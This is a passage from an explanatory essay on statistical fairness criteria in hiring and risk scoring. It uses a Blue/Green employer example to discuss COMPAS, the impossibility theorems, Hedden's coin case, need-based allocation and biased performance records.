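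In the same year, Richard Darlington put these ideas into a common form, using correlations among group membership, test score and later performance. He compared four rules for how strongly a fair test may correlate with group membership. The last column of the table is based on assumed correlations of 0.2 between performance and group membership, as in Darlington's graph, and 0.5 between performance and test score.

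| Rule | Fair correlation between group and test score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | Group–performance correlation ÷ test–performance correlation | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | Group–performance correlation | 0.2 |
| No direct link between group and score once performance is known | Group–performance correlation × test–performance correlation | 0.1 |
| Statistical parity | Zero | 0 |

Darlington showed that Cleary's and Thorndike's rules agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or performance is unrelated to group membership. These are essentially the two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found 45 years later. Darlington's result concerns correlations, however, so it is not the same theorem. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that his rules match modern criteria exactly only if the variables follow a normal distribution.

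The table also shows that Cleary's rule, oddly, allows test scores to correlate more strongly with group membership when the test is worse at predicting performance. Thorndike's rule lies between the first and third rules, but Darlington did not expect it to settle the argument, warning that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

Other researchers soon defined most of the criteria that computer scientists use now. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true-positive rates, and Robert Linn described predictive parity without endorsing it. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick examined equal error rates in 1976 but rejected them, partly because they believed equal error rates required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that this belief was mistaken. The employer in the running example can equalize both error rates if it gives up predictive parity.

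Research on the definitions then largely stopped. Petersen and Novick thought comparing criteria obscured the real problem, which was to find a rational basis for compensating disadvantaged people. They wanted test users to state how much they valued each outcome and then maximize expected utility. Linn argued that every criterion already contained values and that people should discuss those values openly. Cole wrote in 2001 that three decades of research had produced no analysis that could unequivocally establish whether a test was fair.

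### COMPAS and the return of the argument

The dispute resumed in 2016 over COMPAS, a Northpointe product that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida. In one of its examples, a woman with four juvenile misdemeanours who had taken a child's bike and scooter scored 8 and did not reoffend, while a man with two earlier armed robberies scored 3 and later committed grand theft.

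ProPublica found a pattern in the full data, which is stronger evidence than two cases. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black people were about half as likely as white people to have been labelled low-risk.

Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, since defendants labeled high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Other researchers found that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants confirmed that both sides had described the data correctly. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so the two sides' criteria could not both be met.

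Her identity also shows how much of the disparity the base rates can explain. If the two groups had the same predictive value and the same true-positive rate, the false-positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also identified a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did. Lowering the false-positive rate for Black defendants to match that of white defendants while keeping predictive parity would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

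The scores may still have been unfair. Chouldechova points out that the data record rearrests, and the police never identify many offenders. If the police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, the measured base rates are wrong, and so is any test of calibration based on them. An employer has the same problem if it measures performance by ratings from biased supervisors.

Errors also harm different people in hiring than in court. In court, the extra false positives in the group with the higher base rate are defendants who may be punished too harshly because of their high scores. In hiring, a high score helps the applicant, so the false positives in that group are weak candidates who get jobs. The people with the strongest complaint are good candidates from the other group who are rejected.

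### Why no finite checklist is enough

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite set of criteria can establish that two groups' data are the same. Employers who respond to these conflicts by choosing a set of compatible criteria could therefore treat a system as fair even though the groups' data still differ.

Suppose half the Blues and half the Greens have a degree, and half of each group have relevant experience. The groups match on both measures. But every Blue with a degree also has experience, while no Green with a degree does. A screen that requires both would pass half the Blues and none of the Greens. Adding "has both" to the list of measures would reveal this difference, but with richer data there is always another difference that the longer list misses.

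Each criterion in the proof compares the groups' averages of some quantity calculated from an applicant's features, such as whether a screen selects her. The proof represents the whole difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. The groups satisfy a criterion if the arrow is at right angles to its direction. If they satisfy every criterion on the list but their data differ, the arrow has some length and is at right angles to every direction on the list. The arrow's own direction is then another criterion, which the groups fail. Adding it to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the same argument applies to the longer list.

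This result doesn't depend on base rates, so it holds even when the criteria of Kleinberg and colleagues are compatible. An infinite list of criteria helps only if it covers enough of the possible differences. For example, equal selection rates at every possible cut-off establish independence for a score. Calibration also amounts to infinitely many conditions, but they involve only scores and outcomes, so they can't detect differences in other features.

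Matsui Smola and Smola argue that the older conflicts follow from their theorem, because anyone who tries to escape it needs such complete lists, and complete lists for two different notions of fairness are incompatible. But the conflicts arise well before a list is complete, because Kleinberg and colleagues needed only the average scores in each group to prove their theorem.

The theorem also uses a very demanding idea of fairness, which counts any difference between the groups' data as a possible source of unfairness. Two groups of applicants might differ only in their hobbies, which an employer could ignore without harming anyone. The researchers accept that whether a difference matters depends on the decision. They also note that finite lists can be enough when the data take only finitely many values, or when the user cares about a limited class of criteria. In the running example, scores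 can only be 0.8 or 0.2, so comparing the share of each group that scored 0.8 shows whether the two score distributions are equal.

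## What the proof says about equality, equity and need

Equality, equity and need conflict when jobs are scarce, but the theorem does not show this. The three principles would conflict even if an employer could predict everyone's performance perfectly, which is one of the two cases where all the fairness criteria in the proof can hold together. The theorem matters most to people who have already chosen equity, because calibration and equal error rates are both ways of respecting merit that an employer can't yet observe. It applies to need only if the score predicts need.

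### Matching criteria to principles

Several researchers have tried to match each criterion to a principle. In *Do the Ends Justify the Means?* (2021), Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues classify demographic parity (another name for statistical parity) as an equality ideal, and equalized odds (equal error rates) and equal opportunity (equal true-positive rates alone) as equity ideals.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Module 3*, a set of teaching notes by the same researchers, gives the example of a job that many unqualified men apply for. Demographic parity then reduces the number of qualified women hired, while the other two criteria don't. In the running example, if another 100 Blues apply who have no chance of doing the job well, the Greens become a third of the applicants, so under parity their offers fall from 35 to 23. An employer who equalizes true-positive rates can ignore the new applicants,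 because none of them would perform well.

The match is only loose, however. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) links the criteria to beliefs about the facts. Two people may agree that a system should not add to the real differences between groups. That aim leads to demographic parity if they believe the groups are equal despite the recorded differences, and to equalized odds if they believe the recorded differences are accurate. So an employer who cares only about merit may still want equal offer rates, if it thinks the Greens are just as good and the measure of performance is inaccurate.

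Equalized odds can't be all that equity requires, because a lottery satisfies equalized odds even though it ignores merit. If all 200 applicants have a 35% chance of an offer, good Blues have the same chance as good Greens, and bad Blues have the same chance as bad Greens.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) explain such cases well in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* In their view, a theory of justice describes how benefits should ideally be distributed among individuals. Real systems always depart from that ideal, and fairness criteria measure whether the departures fall more heavily on one group. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a bank clerk who decides on loans by tossing a coin. Many people who could repay get nothing, but neither group suffers more. They also imagine a teacher who gives a C to every member of a small group of students who deserve a B. Most of the class gets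 the right grade, but all the mistakes fall on one group. An employer has to check for both problems, and Hertweck and colleagues accept that reducing one can make the other worse.

*From fair predictions to just decisions?* argues that fair predictions and just decisions cannot conflict, and it applies the principles of justice only at the decision step. It defines a prediction as fair if its errors do not vary systematically with any characteristic of the candidates, even one that discrimination law ignores, such as being left-handed. One proposed test is to regress the errors on the candidates' known features, which should explain none of the variation in the errors.

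The score in the running example would pass this test, because it is right on average for high and low scorers in both groups. But Greens who would perform well still have lower scores than equally good Blues. The test in effect checks calibration, and it doesn't detect unequal error rates. The article allows readers to substitute another definition of fairness while keeping its account of justice. If fairness is defined as equal error rates, it does conflict with justice, because equalizing the rates means losing nine of the 56 good hires that ranking by merit produces.

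Hertweck, Heitz and Loi had earlier worked with Joachim Baumann on a more general scheme, set out in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann et al., 2023). It describes a fairness criterion by four choices: how much each decision benefits or harms a person, which groups to compare, what gives people different claims, and what pattern the benefits should follow. The standard criteria all use equality as the pattern, but they differ over who has an equal claim.

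| Criterion | People who have an equal claim |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Everyone |
| Equal error rates | People with the same true outcome |
| Predictive parity | People the employer selected |
| Calibration | People with the same score |

The scheme is useful because it makes an employer state assumptions that a formula leaves unstated. For example, its entry for predictive parity is an odd account of desert, because it makes an applicant's claim depend on whether the employer has already selected her. But the scheme treats the standard criteria as forms of distributive justice in their own right, which the later paper by three of its four authors calls too simplistic. The lottery suggests that the later paper is right, because it shows that a rule can satisfy a criterion based on merit without rewarding merit.

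### Conflict without prediction errors

Suppose the employer knew which 82 of the 200 applicants would perform well. The table compares the 70 offers the employer would then make with those it would make using the scores. The comparison assumes that hardship is unrelated to performance within each group, and that the employer chooses at random among applicants a rule treats alike.

| Rule | Good hires, using scores | Good hires, perfect foresight | Hires in hardship, using scores | Hires in hardship, perfect foresight |
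|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by merit | 56 | 70 | 20 | about 22 |
| Equal group rates, from the top | 47 | 67 | about 25 | about 25 |
| Equal lottery | about 29 | about 29 | about 25 | about 25 |
| Need first | 26 | 26 | 70 | 70 |

With perfect foresight, equal group rates reduce the number of good hires by three instead of nine, but the gap between equity and need widens from 30 good hires to 44. Better prediction therefore reduces the conflict between fairness criteria while increasing the number of good hires lost by ignoring merit.

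Using need as a tie-breaker would help only a little. The 82 good applicants include 26 people in hardship, and the employer could hire all 26 without losing any good hires. The other 44 people in hardship would still have no job.

The conflict also remains when base rates are equal, the theorem's other exceptional case. If 50 Greens scored 0.8, as 50 Blues do, hiring both groups at equal rates would no longer reduce the number of good hires. But hiring the 70 people in hardship would produce only 35 good hires, compared with 56 when hiring by rank, because half of them would be low scorers.

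Equity and need conflict because they rank people by different facts. In the original example, both rules select the 20 high scorers in hardship. Equity gives the other 50 posts to the 50 high scorers who are not in hardship, while need gives them to the 50 low scorers who are. Improving the score would not settle who has the stronger claim.

Different principles can also favour the same person. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* gives the example of a kidney that would do the most good for the patient with the lowest life expectancy. Need and efficiency both favour that patient. They would also agree in hiring if the people in most hardship were the best workers, but an employer can't count on that.

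### Two ways of respecting merit

Under equity, people with equal merit have equal claims. An employer can't know in advance how well applicants will work, so it has to decide what "equal merit" means for them.

One answer is equal expected merit. If the score is calibrated, a Blue and a Green who both score 0.8 have the same chance of performing well, and an employer who ranks by score treats them alike. Calibration makes a ranking by score a ranking by expected merit in both groups, but it doesn't by itself reward merit, since an employer could use the score to hire the worst candidates.

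The other answer is equal actual merit. If a Green scores 0.2 but would be excellent at the job, her score gives her the same claim as the other low scorers, most of whom would do badly. But she has the same claim as the good Blues, 80% of whom get offers, if she is judged by the work she would do. Equal error rates would give good Greens as a group the same chance as good Blues.

Outside the theorem's two exceptional cases, a score can't satisfy both fairness criteria. The disagreement over which one to satisfy is therefore among people who all want jobs to be allocated by merit. Someone who rejects merit as a basis for allocating jobs has no reason to take a side, at least when the score is meant to predict performance.

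*Interpreting Parity Measures* reports an analysis by Hoda Heidari and colleagues that traces the disagreement to views about effort and luck. Predictive parity assumes that the prediction captures people's effort, and that people with the same prediction end up with different outcomes mainly through luck. Equal error rates assume that the outcome itself captures effort. Suppose two applicants both score 0.8, and one of them fails in the job. Arguably, the score is the better guide to what she deserved if she failed because her main client went bankrupt, and the outcome is the better guide if she failed because she stopped trying. Scores and performance ratings alone don't show why she failed.

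Kuppler and colleagues also connect both families of criteria to equality of opportunity, and treat the two as equivalent for practical purposes. The theorem shows that this is a mistake, since an employer often can't satisfy both. Their argument against using either family to distribute errors is better. They argue that merit may entitle someone to a job but not to a more accurate prediction, so everyone should face the same risk of error. They think equal accuracy and an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives come closer to this than either family does.

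In the running example, ranking by score satisfies only one of those two criteria. It classifies 80% of each group correctly, so it satisfies equal accuracy. But it rejects one good Blue for every bad Blue it hires, and four good Greens for every bad Green, so the ratios are very different. Equal accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it treats rejecting a good applicant and hiring a bad one as the same kind of mistake.

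### Equal rates and merit

Statistical parity is the group criterion closest to equality, and it conflicts with both ways of respecting merit. The table shows how each rule affects the two groups, with the figure for Blues first and Greens second. "Good" applicants are those who would perform well.

| Rule | Applicants who get offers | Good applicants who get offers | Bad applicants who get offers | Hires who are good |
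|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by score | 50%, 20% | 80%, 50% | 20%, 6% | 80%, 80% |
| Equal group rates, from the top | 35%, 35% | 56%, 59% | 14%, 24% | 80%, 54% |
| Equal error rates | 38%, 32% | 57%, 57% | 20%, 20% | 75%, 58% |
| Equal lottery | 35%, 35% | 35%, 35% | 35%, 35% | 50%, 32% |
| Need first | 20%, 50% | 20%, 50% | 20%, 50% | 50%, 32% |

Equal group rates satisfy neither equal error rates nor predictive parity here. Good Greens have a slightly better chance of an offer than good Blues, and bad Greens have a much better chance than bad Blues. The results are still fairly close to those under equal error rates, and both rules produce about 47 good hires, so choosing between them may change few offers. Ranking by score differs much more from each rule than the two rules differ from each other.

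The conflict with calibration depends on whether parity applies to scores or to offers. Calibrated scores have different averages when base rates differ, but the employer can still make offers at equal rates without distorting anyone's score. To do this, it uses a different cut-off for each group, as in the second row, so it can't also hold everyone to the same standard. Separating prediction from decision helps because the employer can keep an accurate estimate of each applicant's prospects and argue openly about how much weight to give it.

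### Need as the target variable

Hiring by need does badly in the last table because it gives the groups different offer rates and different error rates, and the Blues it hires are more likely to perform well than its other hires. An auditor who saw only these figures might conclude that the employer had discriminated against Blues, when it had simply made an offer to every applicant in hardship.

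Whether the rule satisfies equal error rates and predictive parity depends on the target variable. If "positive" means "in hardship", the same 70 offers go to every positive applicant and no negative ones in both groups, so the rule satisfies both criteria. It still fails statistical parity, but meeting that criterion would mean moving 15 offers from Greens in hardship to Blues who are not.

Kuppler and colleagues raise the same concern about support for jobseekers. If discrimination makes women more likely than men to stay unemployed, giving both sexes an equal chance of a training place does not account for women's greater risk.

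None of the standard criteria includes need. Baumann and colleagues list it beside merit as something that could give people different claims, but the criteria condition only on the true outcome, the score, the decision or nothing. A variant called conditional statistical parity can include need. It requires equal offer rates across groups among people who share some legitimate characteristic, and an employer could choose hardship as that characteristic. Hiring by need would then satisfy the criterion, since everyone in hardship would get an offer and nobody else would.

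Need can also affect how much a job offer is worth, but the usual form of statistical parity treats every offer as an equal benefit. Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary drug that cures cancer but gives some patients side effects twice as bad as living with the disease for another year. The side effects are more common in a minority group, and the hospital treats anyone who has a better than even chance of avoiding them. To equalize treatment rates, it would have to treat additional minority patients, who could expect to end up worse off. Similarly, a weak candidate with savings might be better off without a job he would soon lose, while someone facing eviction might badly need even three months' wages.

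If the employer can verify hardship directly, it has nothing to predict and the theorem doesn't apply. But need often depends on what would happen later, such as whether a rejected applicant would still be out of work in a year, or on facts that applicants prefer to keep private. The employer then has to estimate need with a score, and the theorem applies whenever the groups differ in the share of people who are needy.

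Suppose our employer can't ask about hardship and estimates it from postcodes and employment histories. Its score is calibrated.

| Group | Hardship score | Applicants | In hardship | Not in hardship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Blue | 0.05 | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| Green | 0.8 | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Green | 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 38 |

There are 80 high scorers for 70 posts, so the employer draws lots among them. On average, 56 of the 70 people in hardship get an offer. The chance of an offer is 84% for Greens in hardship and 70% for Blues in hardship. Among people not in hardship, it is 21% for Greens and 4% for Blues. Both kinds of error now favour the Greens, whereas both favoured the Blues when the score predicted performance. Needy Blues whose circumstances look comfortable on paper have the strongest complaint.

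An employer who hires by need still has to decide whether to compare everyone in each group or only those who needed the job. If the principle is that everyone should have enough, Hertweck and colleagues propose comparing the share of each whole group that reaches the minimum. If a job lifts people out of hardship and nothing else does, 94% of Blues and 92% of Greens reach the minimum. The Greens look slightly worse off by this measure, although a Green in hardship was more likely to get a job than a Blue in hardship.

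Some public bodies already use predictions to direct help. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes work with Allegheny County's Department of Human Services on a system for reaching people who could benefit from rental assistance. The thesis also discusses a widely used healthcare algorithm that was meant to find patients with high needs. The algorithm used healthcare costs as a proxy for need and favoured white patients over Black patients.

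*From fair predictions to just decisions?* explains that spending on treatment is a poor proxy for need because poorer patients can't spend as much as wealthier ones with the same needs. A score could predict spending equally accurately for every group and still direct help to the wrong people. Similarly, an employer who measured need by months out of work would underestimate the need of someone who had taken the first badly paid job available and still couldn't cover the rent.

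## Which criterion should give way when base rates differ

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when two groups have different base rates, an imperfect score can't be calibrated and also balanced for both good and bad applicants. Some philosophers reply that fairness doesn't require all three conditions. Other researchers ask whether the base rates really differ, or whether the gap comes from how employers record performance.

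### Coins that break ten criteria

Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual criteria that fairness might require. A single perfectly fair system that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require it. Hedden uses an invented system because people would dispute whether any real one was fair.

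In Hedden's example, each person receives a random coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then goes at random into room A or room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, a predictor uses the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method would predict as well. It seems obvious that the predictor doesn't treat anyone unfairly because of the room they are in.

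Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and eight with coins labeled 0.125, while room B has ten with coins labeled 0.6 and ten with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labeled rates, ten of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The false-negative rate in the table is the share of people with heads for whom the system predicts tails.

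| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Predictions of tails that are right | 88% | 60% |
| False-positive rate ÷ false-negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
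| People with a prediction of heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predictions of heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Each row is a criterion that someone has proposed, and the predictor fails all ten. It passes only calibration, because the label is the true chance. The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are close to 0.5, while those in room A are mostly far from it.

The argument also applies to cases without coins. Hedden points out that we could take any calibrated system, such as one that predicts loan defaults, and randomly sort the borrowers into two rooms. The same criteria might fail, but nobody would think the system was biased against the borrowers in either room.

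Hedden concedes that race and sex are unlike rooms, because they influence people's lives and have been the basis of oppression. Real groups with equal base rates also probably have more similar spreads of risk than his rooms do. He thinks a calibrated system can still be unfair in other ways, and a fair prediction can contribute to an unjust decision. In such cases, he prefers to change the decision, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group, or the conditions that produced the inequality.

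### Is calibration the right survivor?

Hinsch also thinks that only one side of the conflict concerns procedural fairness, but he chooses equal predictive values, which require the system's positive predictions to be right equally often in each group, and its negative predictions to be as well. He argues that nobody knows in advance which applicants would perform badly. A false-positive rate covers only those applicants, so it doesn't give the risk of error for an applicant whose quality is still unknown. Hinsch treats unequal error rates as a matter of distributive justice.

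He considers an airline passenger who knows that he isn't carrying a bomb. The passenger's risk of being wrongly flagged is the false-positive rate, but security staff can't verify what he knows. Hinsch replies that staff need not always act on what other people know about themselves, and adds that a job applicant usually can't foresee her own productivity any better than the employer can.

This is a reasonable argument against making error rates the test of a procedure. But the coin predictor's positive predictions are right 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B, so it would be unfair by Hinsch's criterion unless he tolerated a gap that large. Hedden's example therefore counts against both equal error rates and predictive parity, the criterion Northpointe used to defend COMPAS.

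Calibration has problems too. *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) describes a grader who marks 606 exam papers, half by Buddhist students and half by Muslim students. The grader gives an A to 300 Muslims and three Buddhists, and a B to everyone else. The grades are calibrated, because two-thirds of the As and two-thirds of the Bs are correct in each group. But of the students whose papers deserve an A, only two of the 102 Buddhists get one, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims.

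If an A means a 2/3 chance that a paper deserves an A, and a B means a 1/3 chance, these grades are perfectly calibrated. Hedden can answer that calibration isn't sufficient for fairness, and that the grader seems to be looking at the students' religion instead of their papers. However, he also discusses a case where the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a 10% coin and everyone in room B has a 30% coin. The only calibrated prediction then depends on the room, and Hedden is inclined to accept it. The grader is worse because the grader could have read the papers. So a calibrated system may be unfair partly because it ignores better information.

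The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports Lily Hu's objection to the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. A score may be calibrated for Blues and Greens but not for the other groups they belong to. Suppose 40 of the 80 low-scoring Greens have a driving licence, and 12 of those 40 would perform well, but only four of the 40 without a licence would. A score of 0.2 then means a 30% chance of performing well for Greens with a licence and a 10% chance for those without. Only a perfect score is calibrated for every possible group, so defenders of calibration have to say which groups matter, and why.

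In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that when no algorithm is involved, people don't normally think a lack of calibration makes hiring unfairly biased. Candidates a recruiter rates as "strong" might turn out well more often if they graduated from one university rather than another. Few people would call the recruiter unfair for that alone, though they might if the groups were men and women.

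A condition weaker than calibration might also be enough. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose one called Spanning in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration, Spanning can hold together with equal error rates in nontrivial cases. An employer who required Spanning instead of calibration would avoid the conflict in the theorem, but would no longer know that a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance.

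### Unequal errors as a warning sign

Deborah Hellman, the legal scholar who described compounding injustice, made a more modest case for error rates in 2020. In Hedden's account, she compares the ratio of false-positive to false-negative rates in each group and treats a difference as evidence of unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. The ratio can show how someone weighs the two kinds of mistake. An employer who was more afraid of hiring a bad Green than a bad Blue would demand more of Greens, and so reject more good Greens and hire fewer bad ones.

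The running example has this pattern. Under ranking by score, the ratio is 1 for Blues (20% to 20%) and about 0.12 for Greens (6% to 50%). The evidence is misleading here, because the employer used the same cut-off for everyone and the ratios differ because far more Greens have low scores. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence, and says that the strength of this evidence depends on the base rates and on how many cases in each group are clear. An employer who publishes its cut-offs can rebut this particular suspicion.

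According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King hold a similar view, that fairness requires caring equally about each group. Lazar and Stone's test is more demanding. They think a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its users could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for the advantaged group.

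Our employer meets the overall accuracy criterion but hires a smaller share of the good Greens than of the good Blues. Suppose a short work test would pick out 16 of the 80 low-scoring Greens, 14 of whom would perform well. The employer could hire those 16 and fill the other 54 posts by lottery from the 70 people who scored 0.8. It would then expect 57 good hires instead of 56. A good Green's chance of an offer would rise from 50% to 82%, but a good Blue's would fall from 80% to 62%, so the employer ought to give low-scoring Blues the test as well.

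If such a test exists and is cheap, the good Greens have a strong complaint against an employer who doesn't use it, even though the original score was calibrated. The complaint is much weaker if nobody can find a test that works. Trying extra assessments on people with low scores would therefore resolve some of the disagreement about error rates.

*People Are Not Coins*, a reply to Hedden that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published in summary, accepts that the criteria he rejects aren't necessary for every system, but maintains that they might still be necessary for some of the most widely used ones. One obvious difference is that the label on a coin gives that coin's own chance of heads, while a hiring score depends on how other people with similar applications performed. A good Green with a low score can object that it reflects those other people's record, an objection that nobody in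 Hedden's rooms can make.

### What gives people equal claims

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, point out that critics of COMPAS gave no clear argument for why unequal error rates were discriminatory. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari try to supply what such an argument needs. They start from whatever justifies giving some people better outcomes than others, which might be need, responsibility or contribution. Under their principle, fair equality of chances, people who are equal in that respect should have the same prospects whichever socially important group they belong to.

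The principle doesn't specify what justifies unequal outcomes, and the choice of justification makes a large difference. The table applies several justifications to the same 70 offers, which were made by ranking applicants on the score.

| People with equal claims | Blues who get offers | Greens who get offers |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50% | 20% |
| Applicants in hardship | 50% | 20% |
| Applicants who would perform well | 80% | 50% |
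| Applicants who scored 0.8 | 100% | 100% |

The offers are fair to both groups only if people's claims to jobs depend on their expected merit, as in the last answer. Anyone who thinks these claims depend on actual merit has reason to prefer equal error rates.

Loi and colleagues show that equal error rates and equal predictive values correspond to incompatible interpretations of the principle. They accept that in many cases neither criterion is relevant to fairness.

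Hinsch worries that if several criteria are valid, developers will go "fairness shopping" and choose the one that suits their economic interests. This is a serious objection to leaving the choice to each employer. A regulator could reduce the problem by making employers declare what they think justifies a job offer before they see how a system treats each group. Applicant data can often show whether an employer has acted on the justification it declared, but not which justification is right.

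### Two assumptions about the records

So far we have treated the base rates of 50% and 32% as facts about Blues and Greens. A real employer would know them only through its records. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the quality that matters to a decision, which nobody can observe directly, from the measurement used in its place. For example, an employer cares about ability but sees a supervisor's rating.

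Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions about how measurements relate to the quality that matters. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are accurate, so the 18-point gap is real. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups don't differ in that quality, so the whole gap is a distortion. Some people use the second assumption as a policy, treating groups as equal because they think past injustice shouldn't count against anyone. That policy needs a moral argument, such as the one for statistical parity, and evidence about ability can't refute it.

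*Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018; also titled *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*) proves the link between these assumptions and the fairness criteria. Under its definition, a system amplifies disparity if the gap between the groups' selection rates is larger than the true gap in the relevant quality.

If the records are accurate, equal error rates prevent this. With the same true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) in both groups,

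gap in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates

When error rates are equal across groups, the gap in selection rates can't be larger than the gap in base rates, because TPR − FPR is between −1 and 1. For our employer, equal error rates produce a gap of about seven points, while ranking by score produces one of 30 points. Ranking by score therefore amplifies the disparity even if the records are perfectly accurate.

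If the groups are really equal, only statistical parity avoids amplifying disparities, but it limits accuracy if they are not. Yeom and Tschantz prove that if the groups' true rates differ by 18 percentage points, a system with equal selection rates can classify at most 91% of people correctly, averaged over the two groups, even with perfect information.

Predictive parity doesn't limit amplification under either assumption. A system can satisfy it while selecting nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other. The amplification measure also misses some injustices. If half of each group is good, a system could classify every Blue correctly and every Green wrongly while selecting half of each group.

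Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption is ever exactly true, so they introduce α, the share of the recorded gap that is real. The gap in selection rates should then be at most α times the recorded gap. If α is 1, our employer could offer up to 44 posts to Blues and the other 26 to Greens. If α is 0.5, the limit is 39 Blues, and if α is 0, each group gets 35. People with different worldviews can then express their disagreement as different values of α, but the employer can't determine the right value from its own records.

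### What a calibration check misses

After ranking by score, our employer has performance records only for the 50 Blues and 20 Greens it hired. In each group 80% performed well, so the score passes a calibration check. But the check covers none of the 130 people who scored 0.2. If 40% of the low-scoring Greens would have performed well, instead of 20%, the Greens' true base rate would be 48%, almost the same as the Blues', but the employer's records would not change.

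Even for the high scorers, the check is imprecise when the sample is small. If 16 of 20 Greens perform well, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 58% to 92%.

Human judgment can bias the check in the other direction. If managers interviewed the high scorers and held Greens to a higher standard, the Greens they hired would be unusually good for their scores. Scores that were accurate for Green applicants in general would then look too low.

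The direct remedy is to hire some low scorers at random and see how they do. To distinguish a true rate of 20% from one of 40% with reasonable confidence, an employer would need to hire about 35 low-scoring Greens. If the scores were right, it would end up with about 21 fewer good hires. A large employer could spread this loss over several years, but a small one could hardly absorb it. Partial lotteries would also provide some of this information, though only about people near the cut-off.

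Biased ratings are harder to detect. Suppose that 19 of the 20 Greens do the job well, but their supervisors mark three of them down. The records then list 16 of the 20 as good performers, which matches the score of 0.8 but understates how well the Greens work. If the system learned from ratings by the same supervisors, its predictions share the bias in the records that the employer checks them against. More ratings of the same kind won't help, but the employer could ask outside assessors to judge the work without knowing who did it.

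Past exclusion can also create a real gap in skill. If Greens couldn't get apprenticeships, fewer of them may be able to do the job now. The score then passes the check because it is accurate, and the check does not detect the exclusion. Hinsch adds that when few women have held leadership posts, predictions about female applicants are less reliable because there is less data on successful women.

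An employer could find out how lasting such a gap is by training some Greens and Blues and comparing them afterwards. If six months of training closed the gap, the two groups would have equal base rates for the target variable "would perform well after training", but not for "would perform well on the first day". The employer would still have to decide whether it ought to pay for the training, because the comparison can't show who should pay.

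### Equalizing base rates by deleting records

An employer that suspects its records are biased might adjust them until the groups match. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) tested a common way of doing this, using data from an earlier experiment on age discrimination that sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The résumés were comparable apart from age, so the adjustment's assumption that the groups were equal was true by design. Employers still called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 but only 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

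The researchers trained two models to predict callbacks and counted the top 16% of applicants as selected. To equalize the base rates, they randomly deleted older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. When they then judged one model, a random forest, against employers' actual decisions, it seemed to favour older applicants slightly, with a false-positive rate three percentage points higher for them than for younger ones.

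But those decisions were themselves discriminatory, so Sariola and colleagues estimated how much being young had raised each applicant's chance of a callback. They then removed callbacks from some younger applicants in the test data and gave callbacks to some older ones, using these estimates, until the two groups' callback rates matched. The random forest's false-positive rate, measured against the corrected records, was about four points higher for younger applicants. The second model, a neural network, had a gap of 9.5 points, which the paper reports as a disparity of about 10%. Correcting the training data as well reduced the random forest's gap to 1.7 points.

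Deleting records can make the base rates match, but it doesn't correct individual mistakes. An older applicant whom an employer wrongly rejected is either removed from the data or still recorded as a rejection. So although equal base rates are one of the theorem's two exceptions, an employer can't reach a fair result just by deleting records until the rates match.

The exact size of the disparity is less certain because the corrected records are estimates, both models predicted callbacks only slightly better than chance, and callbacks don't measure performance. The published procedure gives callbacks to the older applicants for whom the estimated effect of age was smallest, which seems inconsistent with its aim of correcting the decisions that depended on age.

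### When screening changes the base rate

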